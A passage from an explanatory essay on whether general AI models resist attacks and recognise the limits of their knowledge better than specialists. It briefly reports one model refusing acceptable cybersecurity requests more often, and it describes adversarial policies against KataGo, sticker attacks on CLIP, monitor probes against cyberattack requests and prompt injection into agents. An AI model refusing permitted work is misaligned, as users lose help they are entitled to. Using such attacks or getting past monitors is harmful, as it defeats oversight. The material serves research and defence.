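They can also turn off the parts of CLIP that respond to text in pictures. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a way to do this without retraining. Its main version lowered the ordinary accuracy of three large CLIP models by at most 0.5 points. Accuracy would presumably fall more on tasks like recognizing shop signs, where the text matters.

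Mistakes like these become more serious when a model controls something. Mislabelling an apple in a photo album is a small nuisance, but a robot that makes the same kind of mistake may pick up the wrong bottle. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies this weakness in household robots, using printed stickers.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go programs are a favourable case for specialists. They play one game with fixed rules far better than people do, and they learn by competing against a strong opponent. If great skill at a narrow task made a system hard to fool, Go programs should be hard to fool.

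Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and during a game it searches ahead before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The researchers trained an attacker only against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's internals.

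Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this completely. A new attacker, trained against the protected version, led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

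The attacker itself lost to amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People can use this weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot the huge advantage of nine extra stones at the start.

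Ordinary good play achieves much less. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage. He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of winning consistently even with that advantage.

The weakness also affected other Go programs. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but it had trained only against KataGo and was too weak to beat most amateurs. Human players have since used the same strategy to beat several other programs.

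### How far the defences helped

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions like those in the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of 400 games against the new version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was this practice on known attacks. The second was to repeatedly train an attacker and then retrain KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third was to build a new program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network, in case the network's design was the cause.

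The table shows how often an attacker trained to beat each program won. The win rates against later versions of KataGo come from Tseng and colleagues' work, including one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by their research group, FAR.AI.

| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72 |
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice on known attacks | 4,096 | 65 |
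| KataGo, December 2023, after practice on known attacks | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice on newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42 |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The May 2024 version did worse than the December 2023 version at the same setting, but it faced a different attacker, so it wasn't necessarily weaker. The defences generally made attacks harder without stopping them. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more. A Go expert later reproduced it by hand, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

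KataGo seems to have learned little from the examples, which is the most worrying result. After nine rounds of training it almost always beat the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker using a slightly different ring won 81% of games at 512 visits. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

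Go champion Ke Jie says the weakness still exists. In August 2026, the Chinese site 凤凰网 quoted him in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) as saying that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing in a deliberately foolish and confusing way. This was a remark on a livestream, not a test, so it is only weak evidence about the newest versions.

As in Go, ordinary strength is a poor guide to how well a program resists a targeted opponent in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that programs closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The result rests on one training run per program, so the exact gap is uncertain.

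### Language models and their safeguards

A user may try to talk a language model into giving help that its developer has forbidden, such as help with a cyberattack. Developers train their models to refuse, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says that current training methods aren't robust enough to rely on. Companies therefore add separate monitors that check requests.

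Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared general and specialist monitors for requests about cyberattacks. The general monitor was a Gemini model instructed to judge each request. The specialists were probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of the model answering the user. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run because the answering model has already done most of the computation.

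The probes were fragile when the data shifted, especially when those trained on short requests were given very long ones. The researchers describe language models as more robust "due to their generality". New probe designs handled the long requests, but the probes also needed varied training data to do well across the other shifts, as the coverage explanation would predict.

Combining the two monitors produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a developer's test of its own system, but it supports using a specialist that takes little compute and sending uncertain cases to a general model.

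Kramár and colleagues write that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who argue that preventing such attacks is extremely difficult and may be impossible. The general monitor's advantage under ordinary distribution shift therefore doesn't show that it can withstand a persistent attacker.

For the same reason, a safeguard's failure rate means little without the attacker's budget. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful requests. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting through at least once in n attempts is:

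1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If a model fails on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. At a 0.5% failure rate, the attacker needs about 600 attempts to reach 95%. In practice the attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, but companies can suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious requests.

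Language models that act as agents are also vulnerable to instructions hidden in the web pages, emails and documents they read while they work. The agent may follow these instructions as though they came from its user. An attacker doesn't need an account with the company, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. Westerhoff and colleagues note that other researchers have placed such instructions inside pictures. The sticky notes in their own study are a simpler version of the problem, in which text in the scene can change the model's answer.

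### Does scale help?

More training data barely reduced CLIP's vulnerability to written notes. Westerhoff and colleagues tested the same design trained on 400 million and on 2 billion LAION image-text pairs, and the two versions scored 69.0% and 69.2%. Larger image networks trained on the same 2 billion pairs weren't reliably better.

Adding a larger language model helped much more. All the versions of the chat model LLaVA in the study use the same OpenAI image network, which scored 33.9% on the photographs with notes when used alone.

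| Model | Accuracy without writing (%) | Accuracy with notes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image network alone | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The chat models answered a written question, while the image network only matched pictures to labels, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the rest. Larger models didn't always do better, and one of Google's Gemma models did worse than a smaller one. Still, GPT-4o lost under 3 points, which suggests that a capable general model can often tell a label from the object it is stuck to. But the notes were the same for every model, and an attacker who adapted to GPT-4o might do better, as new attackers did against each version of KataGo.

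Larger CLIP models also held up better against weak attackers, but not against strong ones. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* tested three sizes of CLIP built on ResNet-50. Against an attacker who could only submit pictures, the smallest scored 30.5%, the middle one 37.6% and the largest 49.0%. Some of this gap reflects the larger models' better accuracy on unaltered images, but they also kept a larger share of that accuracy under attack. All three scored zero against a multi-step attack with full access to the model.

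Extra computation at answering time has been more useful in Go. An undefended KataGo lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million, but 10 million visits can take over an hour per move. Search worked better combined with training on attacks. The new attacker won 81% of games against KataGo after nine rounds of that training when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The final attacker from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, still won 42% at 65,536 visits, so extra search made attacks harder without preventing them.

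The computing power required favours the defender in one respect. Training KataGo to resist a known attack took little of it, and in the nine-round experiment the attackers used 18 times as much as the defences did. But the defender has to prepare for attacks that nobody has found yet, while the attacker needs only one that works. Training the final attacker took 26% of the computing power used to train the program it beat, and training the attacker that won 81% of games took less than 5%. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers.

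That is probably right for a program that anyone can copy and practise against. But a company that runs its model on its own servers can limit how often people query it, watch for repeated attempts and update its defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind, which change while the attacker is learning. Even so, an attack can take a lot of computing to discover and very little effort to reuse. Finding the ring strategy took more than 2,000 days of graphics processor time, and a person could then learn it from game records.

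### What an attacker can reach

The risk from deliberate attacks depends on how well a system resists them, what inputs it accepts, who can send those inputs, and what an attacker gains by succeeding.

| System | Inputs it accepts | Who can supply them | What a successful attack obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | Legal moves | Its opponent | A won game |
| Tumour classifier | Scans | Hospital staff, or someone who can tamper with the files | A wrong diagnosis |
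| CLIP sorting a shop's photographs | Any image, including writing in it | Anyone who can upload a picture | A wrong label |
| General chat assistant | Almost any text, and often images and files | Any user | Help with anything the model knows how to do |
| Agent with access to email and files | All of the above, plus what it reads while working | Users, and anyone who can send it a message or edit a page it visits | Any action the agent has permission to take |

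General models can be attacked in more ways. A written note can fool CLIP because CLIP can read, and hidden instructions can fool an agent because it can follow instructions in whatever it reads. But restricting a system's inputs doesn't make it hard to fool. Attackers beat a superhuman Go program even though they could only place stones or pass.

General agents and specialists differ more consistently in what attackers gain by fooling them than in how hard they are to fool. Suppose attackers fool a specialist in 40% of attempts and cause $100 of damage per successful attack, while they fool a general agent in 1% of attempts and cause $10,000 of damage per successful attack. The expected loss per attempt is $40 for the specialist and $100 for the agent, even though attackers fool the specialist 40 times as often.

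Specialists can also do serious damage if their one task is important. Wang and colleagues point to automated trading and self-driving cars, where failures like KataGo's could be disastrous. The probes that guard Gemini only score requests, but an attacker who fools one may gain access to the general model's abilities.

A widely used general model can also spread one weakness across many products. Every LLaVA model that Westerhoff and colleagues tested uses the same image network from OpenAI, and they lost between 14 and 59 points when the notes appeared. Separate specialists would avoid this if their weaknesses were different, but that isn't guaranteed. Different teams built the Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo with similar training methods, and all three lost to the same trick.

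## Do general models know when they are outside their knowledge?

The paper that introduced CLIP includes a small test of whether people know the limits of their knowledge. Radford and colleagues asked five people to name the breed of cat or dog in photographs, choosing from 37 breeds or answering "I don't know". Without seeing any examples first, the participants got 53.7% right overall and 69.7% right on the photographs they chose to answer, so they declined roughly a quarter. Seeing one example of each breed raised their overall accuracy to about 76%, and almost all of the gain was on photographs they had been unsure about. CLIP scored 93.5% but had to pick a breed every time.

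Abstention only helps if the model would have got most of the declined cases wrong. That requires some calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. But a calibrated forecaster can still lack skill. One who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

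### Why language models make up facts

Language models confabulate partly because some facts follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned them can't work them out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

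Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors would occur even if every sentence in the training data were true. They start from a task that is easier than writing, which is judging whether a statement is valid:

1. Take a collection of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false.
2. Use the language model as a judge. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so count a statement as valid if its probability is above a fixed threshold.
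3. Measure how often this judge is wrong.

They prove that the model's own error rate when writing is tied to the judge's error rate:

err ≥ 2 × err(judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the training data never mention someone's birthday, the judge can only guess, and is wrong about half the time. The formula then gives the model an error rate close to 100%, about the same as picking a date at random.

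The term δ measures the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling would improve its fit to the training text, so training tends to correct the mismatch. A well-trained model therefore states birthdays about as often as its training text does, including birthdays it hasn't learned.

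To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a sample contains ten statements about birthdays. Einstein's appears five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. Turing's method uses the share of statements that appear only once, here 2 in 10, to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get Einstein's wrong, because his birthday appears often in the text.

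The full theorem gives a somewhat weaker guarantee because it subtracts correction terms, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. If a model is calibrated and 20% of facts were seen once, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without a further assumption, the earlier bound also guarantees nothing once the training text is large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it, and derives new bounds to complement the old ones.

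These theorems don't make confabulation inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system combining a question-and-answer database with a calculator could answer the questions it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never confabulate, and it would be about as narrow as a system can be. The theorem doesn't rule it out because it isn't designed to reproduce the range of ordinary text, so δ is large.

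Better models can also avoid some errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counts letters reliably. Distribution shift can also cause errors. For example, Kalai and colleagues suggest that asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be unusual enough in training text to mislead some models. Better reasoning should help with both kinds of error, but it can't supply a birthday that was never in the training data.

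### How tests reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, often partly to reduce confabulation. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's main tests work against this. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up claims.

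Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and happens to get 4 right. Ordinary marking gives the first model 60 points and the second 64, so the model that gave 36 false answers scores higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the stated confidence threshold. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is:

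c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, c, is greater than the threshold, t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3), so the expected score is positive only above 75% confidence. The table shows the expected score for answering at different levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | Ordinary marking (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
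|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a three-point penalty, the cautious model in the earlier example still scores 60, but the guessing model scores 64 − 108 = −44.

The rule works only if the model is well calibrated. A model that is 80% confident but right 60% of the time would answer, because its confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points per question, but it would lose 0.6. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart that shows this for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. They add that models may become less calibrated after reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training.

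Kalai and colleagues want established tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, to adopt this kind of marking. Their claim that ordinary marking rewards guessing follows from simple arithmetic and is hard to dispute. It is less certain that changing the marking would make models much more honest about uncertainty, because their case is based on incentives rather than an experiment.

### Do more capable models make fewer errors?

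*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong answers. A right answer adds one point, a wrong one subtracts one, and declining scores zero, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, published 600 questions at launch, 10% of the total. The test covers business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities.

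The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not the chance that a given answer is false. The shares of all questions that a model gets right, gets wrong, or doesn't fully answer are more useful. They can be calculated from the published scores, because the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

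On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but a net score of only 20. Claude Fable 5.1 had 67% accuracy and a net score of 43 on a later leaderboard, and 68% and 46 on the latest version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the latest version with a net score of 54 and has a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply about 59% accuracy.

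| Model and version of the test | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or only partly right (%) | Score if a wrong answer cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, original version | 57 | 37 | 6 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original version | 67 | 24 | 9 | −5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 45 |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

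Fable 5.1 answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than GPT-5.5 and 13 points fewer incorrectly, though the leaderboards are from different times and the marking may have changed between them. It still rarely declined to answer. When it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about 70% of the time instead of declining.

Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but made far fewer errors. The benchmark's scoring puts them only 8 points apart, while a three-point penalty for errors would put them 43 points apart. The second comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have declined to answer more often if its instructions had mentioned a larger penalty. Carbon's behaviour is probably preferable for someone looking up a drug dose, while Fable's might be better for someone brainstorming leads to check later.

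A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in v1.1, at 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three, which implies it got under half the questions right and left about half or more without a full answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the second of the older leaderboards, at 1%, so it must have declined almost everything it couldn't answer.

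More capable models aren't reliably more cautious. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis' general capability index at release, but its hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but also found that Sonnet 5 refused acceptable requests more often in some cybersecurity tests. Those refusals concern permission rather than knowledge, but they show a similar trade-off, since a model that declines more will usually decline some requests it should have answered.

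The models probably haven't just memorized the answers to the published questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. But the test covers factual recall, and a model that sensibly declines to answer there might not do so in a long legal analysis or a programming task.

### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

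Most specialists can't decline to answer unless their developers add a way to do it. An ordinary image classifier divides its confidence among its categories, and none of them is "something else". It can also become more confident as an input gets stranger. For example, if a classifier with a single input x gives "cat" a score of 2x and "dog" a score of x, the standard formula for turning scores into confidence gives "cat" 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the training inputs were all between −2 and 2, the classifier's confidence in "cat" was at most about 88% during training, but at x = 10 it is 99.995%. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a large class of neural networks shows the same behaviour on inputs far enough from the training data.

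Pretraining has improved models' ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues reported this for image classifiers in 2019 and for language models in 2020. CLIP fits this pattern, with an AUC of 94.7% at telling apart two collections of small images before anyone deliberately altered them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods have a basic flaw. Many of them treat a classifier's uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. But a cat-and-dog classifier may be unsure about a blurred photograph that could show either animal, even though it has seen many like it. It may also be confident about an aeroplane that shares some feature that separates cats from dogs.

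Other methods measure how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used one of these methods to flag pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. Its AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier was never trained to tell cats from dogs, so it represented them in much the same way.

They also tested how well any method of this kind could do by giving a simple detector both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, an advantage real detectors don't have. It still couldn't clearly separate the two on the harder collections. For one common method, keeping only the most useful parts of the representation raised AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the parts that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse on others, so a developer would need to know in advance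 which kind to expect.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data don't fix the mismatch. This is compatible with the gains from pretraining. A model that has seen dogs during pretraining is more likely to represent them differently from cats, so broad training makes it possible to detect many inputs that would fool a specialist. It doesn't help with things that were also missing from the pretraining data. Detection seems to depend on coverage much as accuracy does.

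A model's internal activity may contain better evidence of errors than its stated confidence. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one, a language model must say whether a price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found where the model represents the comparisons this requires. Huang and colleagues copied the activity there from a new question into questions the model had answered correctly, then checked whether the answers changed to match the new question. If they did, the model was probably still using the method that had worked before on the new question.

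This method was better than earlier methods, including confidence scores, at predicting which answers were right when the questions were changed, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. It improved average AUC by 13.84%. So a model may contain usable evidence that its answer is unreliable without expressing it. But the method requires researchers to know how the model solves the task, which is a serious limitation for a model that people use for thousands of different tasks.

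### Models for tables

Tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables such as medical records or loan applications, show what can happen when broad training leaves out unfamiliar cases. Two leading examples, TabPFN and TabICL, learn from millions of synthetic tables. A user then gives them a table with some answers missing, and they predict those answers from the completed rows without further training. They have often done better than decision-tree methods, which analysts train separately on each table.

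In the synthetic tables, the new rows always come from the same source as the rows with answers, so the models get no practice with rows that don't belong. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 shifts between the rows with answers and the new rows. Accuracy fell by 15.6 points on heart disease records and by 83.5 points on a table of forest types, where the new rows came from elevations with different trees. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on a table of incomes.

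They also give a theoretical reason to expect some failures to be silent. These models predict by comparing a new row with the labelled rows and weighting some more heavily. If the new row is so unusual that all the labelled rows get about equal weight, a simplified one-layer model returns the same prediction whatever the row contains. That prediction may still be right by luck. In the income table, the shifted group was women, who had high incomes less often, so always predicting "low income" would be fairly accurate.

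Real tabular models have many layers, and Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues call the constant prediction "the limit point of a trend" rather than a description of any experiment. Other evidence suggests that the models don't start making constant predictions as soon as they leave the range of their data. *TabularMath* (2026) turned arithmetic word problems into tables and tested models on answers beyond the range in the labelled rows. TabPFN's predictions still followed the right answers, with a median R² of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

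TabPFN's predictions were exactly right only 7.8% of the time, and in 70 of 100 groups of problems it got none right. Decision-tree methods, the specialists in this comparison, got at most 0.2% right because they can't predict a value above the highest one in their training data. TabPFN, the general model, did better, but its errors were harder to spot because a slightly wrong number that follows the trend is more plausible than one stuck at the old maximum.

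Its confidence can also stay high when it shouldn't. *GOTabPFN* (2026), which describes a version of TabPFN for tables with very many columns, tested it on a medical dataset called Colon. The model's average confidence was 97% on real rows, 88% on rows with every column blanked out, and 81% on random noise. The paper takes the decrease as a sign that the model isn't uniformly overconfident. But a blank row contains no information about the patient, so 88% confidence would be justified only if about 88% of patients belonged to one group.

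Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues built an alarm called CALD to detect harmful shifts. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its earlier predictions on a batch of new rows while still getting some familiar, labelled rows right. These goals conflict when the new rows resemble the familiar ones, so if the model can easily do both, the new rows are probably different.

Averaged over the seven shifts that lowered accuracy by about 5 points or more, the TabICL version of CALD raised the alarm 95% of the time. A simple check on the model's confidence did equally well. On the seven shifts that did little or no harm, CALD correctly raised no alarm 57% of the time, compared with 45% for the simple check. The comparison slightly favours CALD, because one of its settings was chosen using known examples of the shifts. These failures therefore go unnoticed mainly because nobody is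 checking for them. The alarms are also based on batches of 128 rows, so they can warn a hospital that this month's patients look different but not which patient's prediction is wrong.

The false alarms occur because an alarm that measures unfamiliarity reacts to changes in the data whether or not they affect the error rate. Suppose a hospital's model gets 20% of cases wrong for older patients and 5% for younger ones. If the share of older patients rises from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 12.5%. If the hospital instead starts seeing younger patients from a new district who are just as easy to diagnose, the error rate stays the same, but the alarm still reacts because the data look different.

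### What breadth changes

Broad training leaves fewer gaps in a model's knowledge and gives it more ways to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't seem to teach the model to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 both had very broad training, but Fable gave wrong answers more than four times as often on the same test. The difference probably comes mostly from training after pretraining, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives.

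Specialists don't have a general advantage here either. A question-and-answer database can stay within its knowledge because its designers decided in advance what it would answer, while an image classifier or a tree-based model gives an answer for any input it receives. But people can screen a specialist's inputs more easily. A clinic can check that every file sent to its chest X-ray classifier is a chest X-ray, whereas nobody can write a similar check for whether a question falls within a language model's knowledge.

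Breadth also makes the remaining errors harder to notice. A classifier that labels an aeroplane "cat" is obviously wrong, but a made-up birthday looks just like a real one. Errors become harder to find as they become rarer. Among the questions that each model answered either correctly or incorrectly, GPT-5.5 was wrong about 39% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon about 7%. If errors are independent, someone who checks ten answers has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake from GPT-5.5, but only about a 50% chance with Carbon. Someone who finds no mistakes may wrongly conclude that the model only answers when it knows.

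## Can a model be trained broadly and still be a narrow tool?

A builder can make a narrow tool by adapting a broadly trained model to one job. The tumour classifier described earlier, for example, learned from many kinds of image but can give only two answers. Ideally, such a tool would keep the robustness that comes from broad training and lose the abilities that make a general model risky. But the robustness may not survive the adaptation, and the adaptation may not really remove the other abilities.

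### Robustness fades as the model specializes

Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP by keeping its image network fixed and fitting a new final layer to ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, an improvement that had taken the field about three years. But accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet's household objects and 4.7 on the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. It barely changed on the two video tests and rose noticeably only on ImageNetV2, which copies ImageNet's collection process. Almost all of the improvement was therefore specific to photographs like ImageNet's.

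When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP with only 16 labelled examples per category, the adapted model matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. Its effective robustness shrank further as they added examples, and was mostly gone when they used the whole training set.

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took models pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and tested them after every pass through the training data. Effective robustness peaked partway through and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Models trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

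At their peak, the pretrained models correctly classified 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong. After that point, their accuracy under shift kept rising along with their ImageNet accuracy, but their advantage over ordinary models with the same ImageNet score shrank. Andreassen and colleagues tried several remedies, including changing the learning rate and training only the last layer, but none kept this effective robustness high once the model was very accurate.

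Some of the decline may come from how robustness is measured. Shi and colleagues showed that when ImageNet is the ordinary test, a model that hasn't trained on it tends to look more robust than it is. Training the model on ImageNet removes that advantage. But this can't explain CLIP's lower scores on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, because those scores measure accuracy directly.

### How fine-tuning distorts good features

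An image network can be divided into a large lower part, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a small last layer, which turns the features into an answer. A builder can train only the last layer or fine-tune the whole network. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why fine-tuning everything can do harm:

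1. The builder replaces the old last layer with a new one, which usually starts with random weights or zeros.
2. The new layer's early answers are bad, so training changes both the last layer and the features to correct them.
3. The features change mostly for inputs like the training examples. Features for very different inputs change less.
4. The last layer ends up suited to the changed features. On unfamiliar inputs it receives features that are closer to the old ones, so it gets the answer wrong.

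For example, suppose each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced an ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 2. But x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning examples.

If the builder trains only the last layer, it learns to multiply by 2, and the model is right for every input. If the builder trains every layer, starting with a multiplier of zero, the multiplier and the weight on x₁ grow together. Under gradual training they settle at about 1.25 and 1.60, whose product is 2, so the model fits its training examples perfectly. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ was zero in every training example. The model therefore computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂ and outputs 1.25 instead of 2 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

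Stopping early wouldn't help, since the multiplier never gets above 1.25 during training. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple two-layer networks, assuming good pretrained features and a large shift.

The example also suggests a fix. If the multiplier starts at 2, the model makes no errors on its training examples, so fine-tuning doesn't change the feature. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. They compared the methods on ten distribution shifts, such as training on satellite images of North America and testing on images of Africa and Europe.

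| Method | Average accuracy on familiar data (%) | Average accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train only the last layer | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Train the last layer, then the whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The difference was largest for models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and the two-step method 80.7%. Full fine-tuning did better than training the last layer alone in only two of the ten shifts, both of which use test sets designed to resemble the original data closely.

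Measurements inside the networks partly support the explanation. In one experiment, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. The two-step method moved both by about 0.001, which is stronger evidence that a good starting point protects the features.

A bad starting point can't be the whole problem, though. CLIP can start with a last layer built from the category names instead of a random one. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started from that layer, and full fine-tuning still lowered CLIP's average accuracy on five ImageNet shifts from 73.4% to 68.6%.

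### Averaging the old and new models

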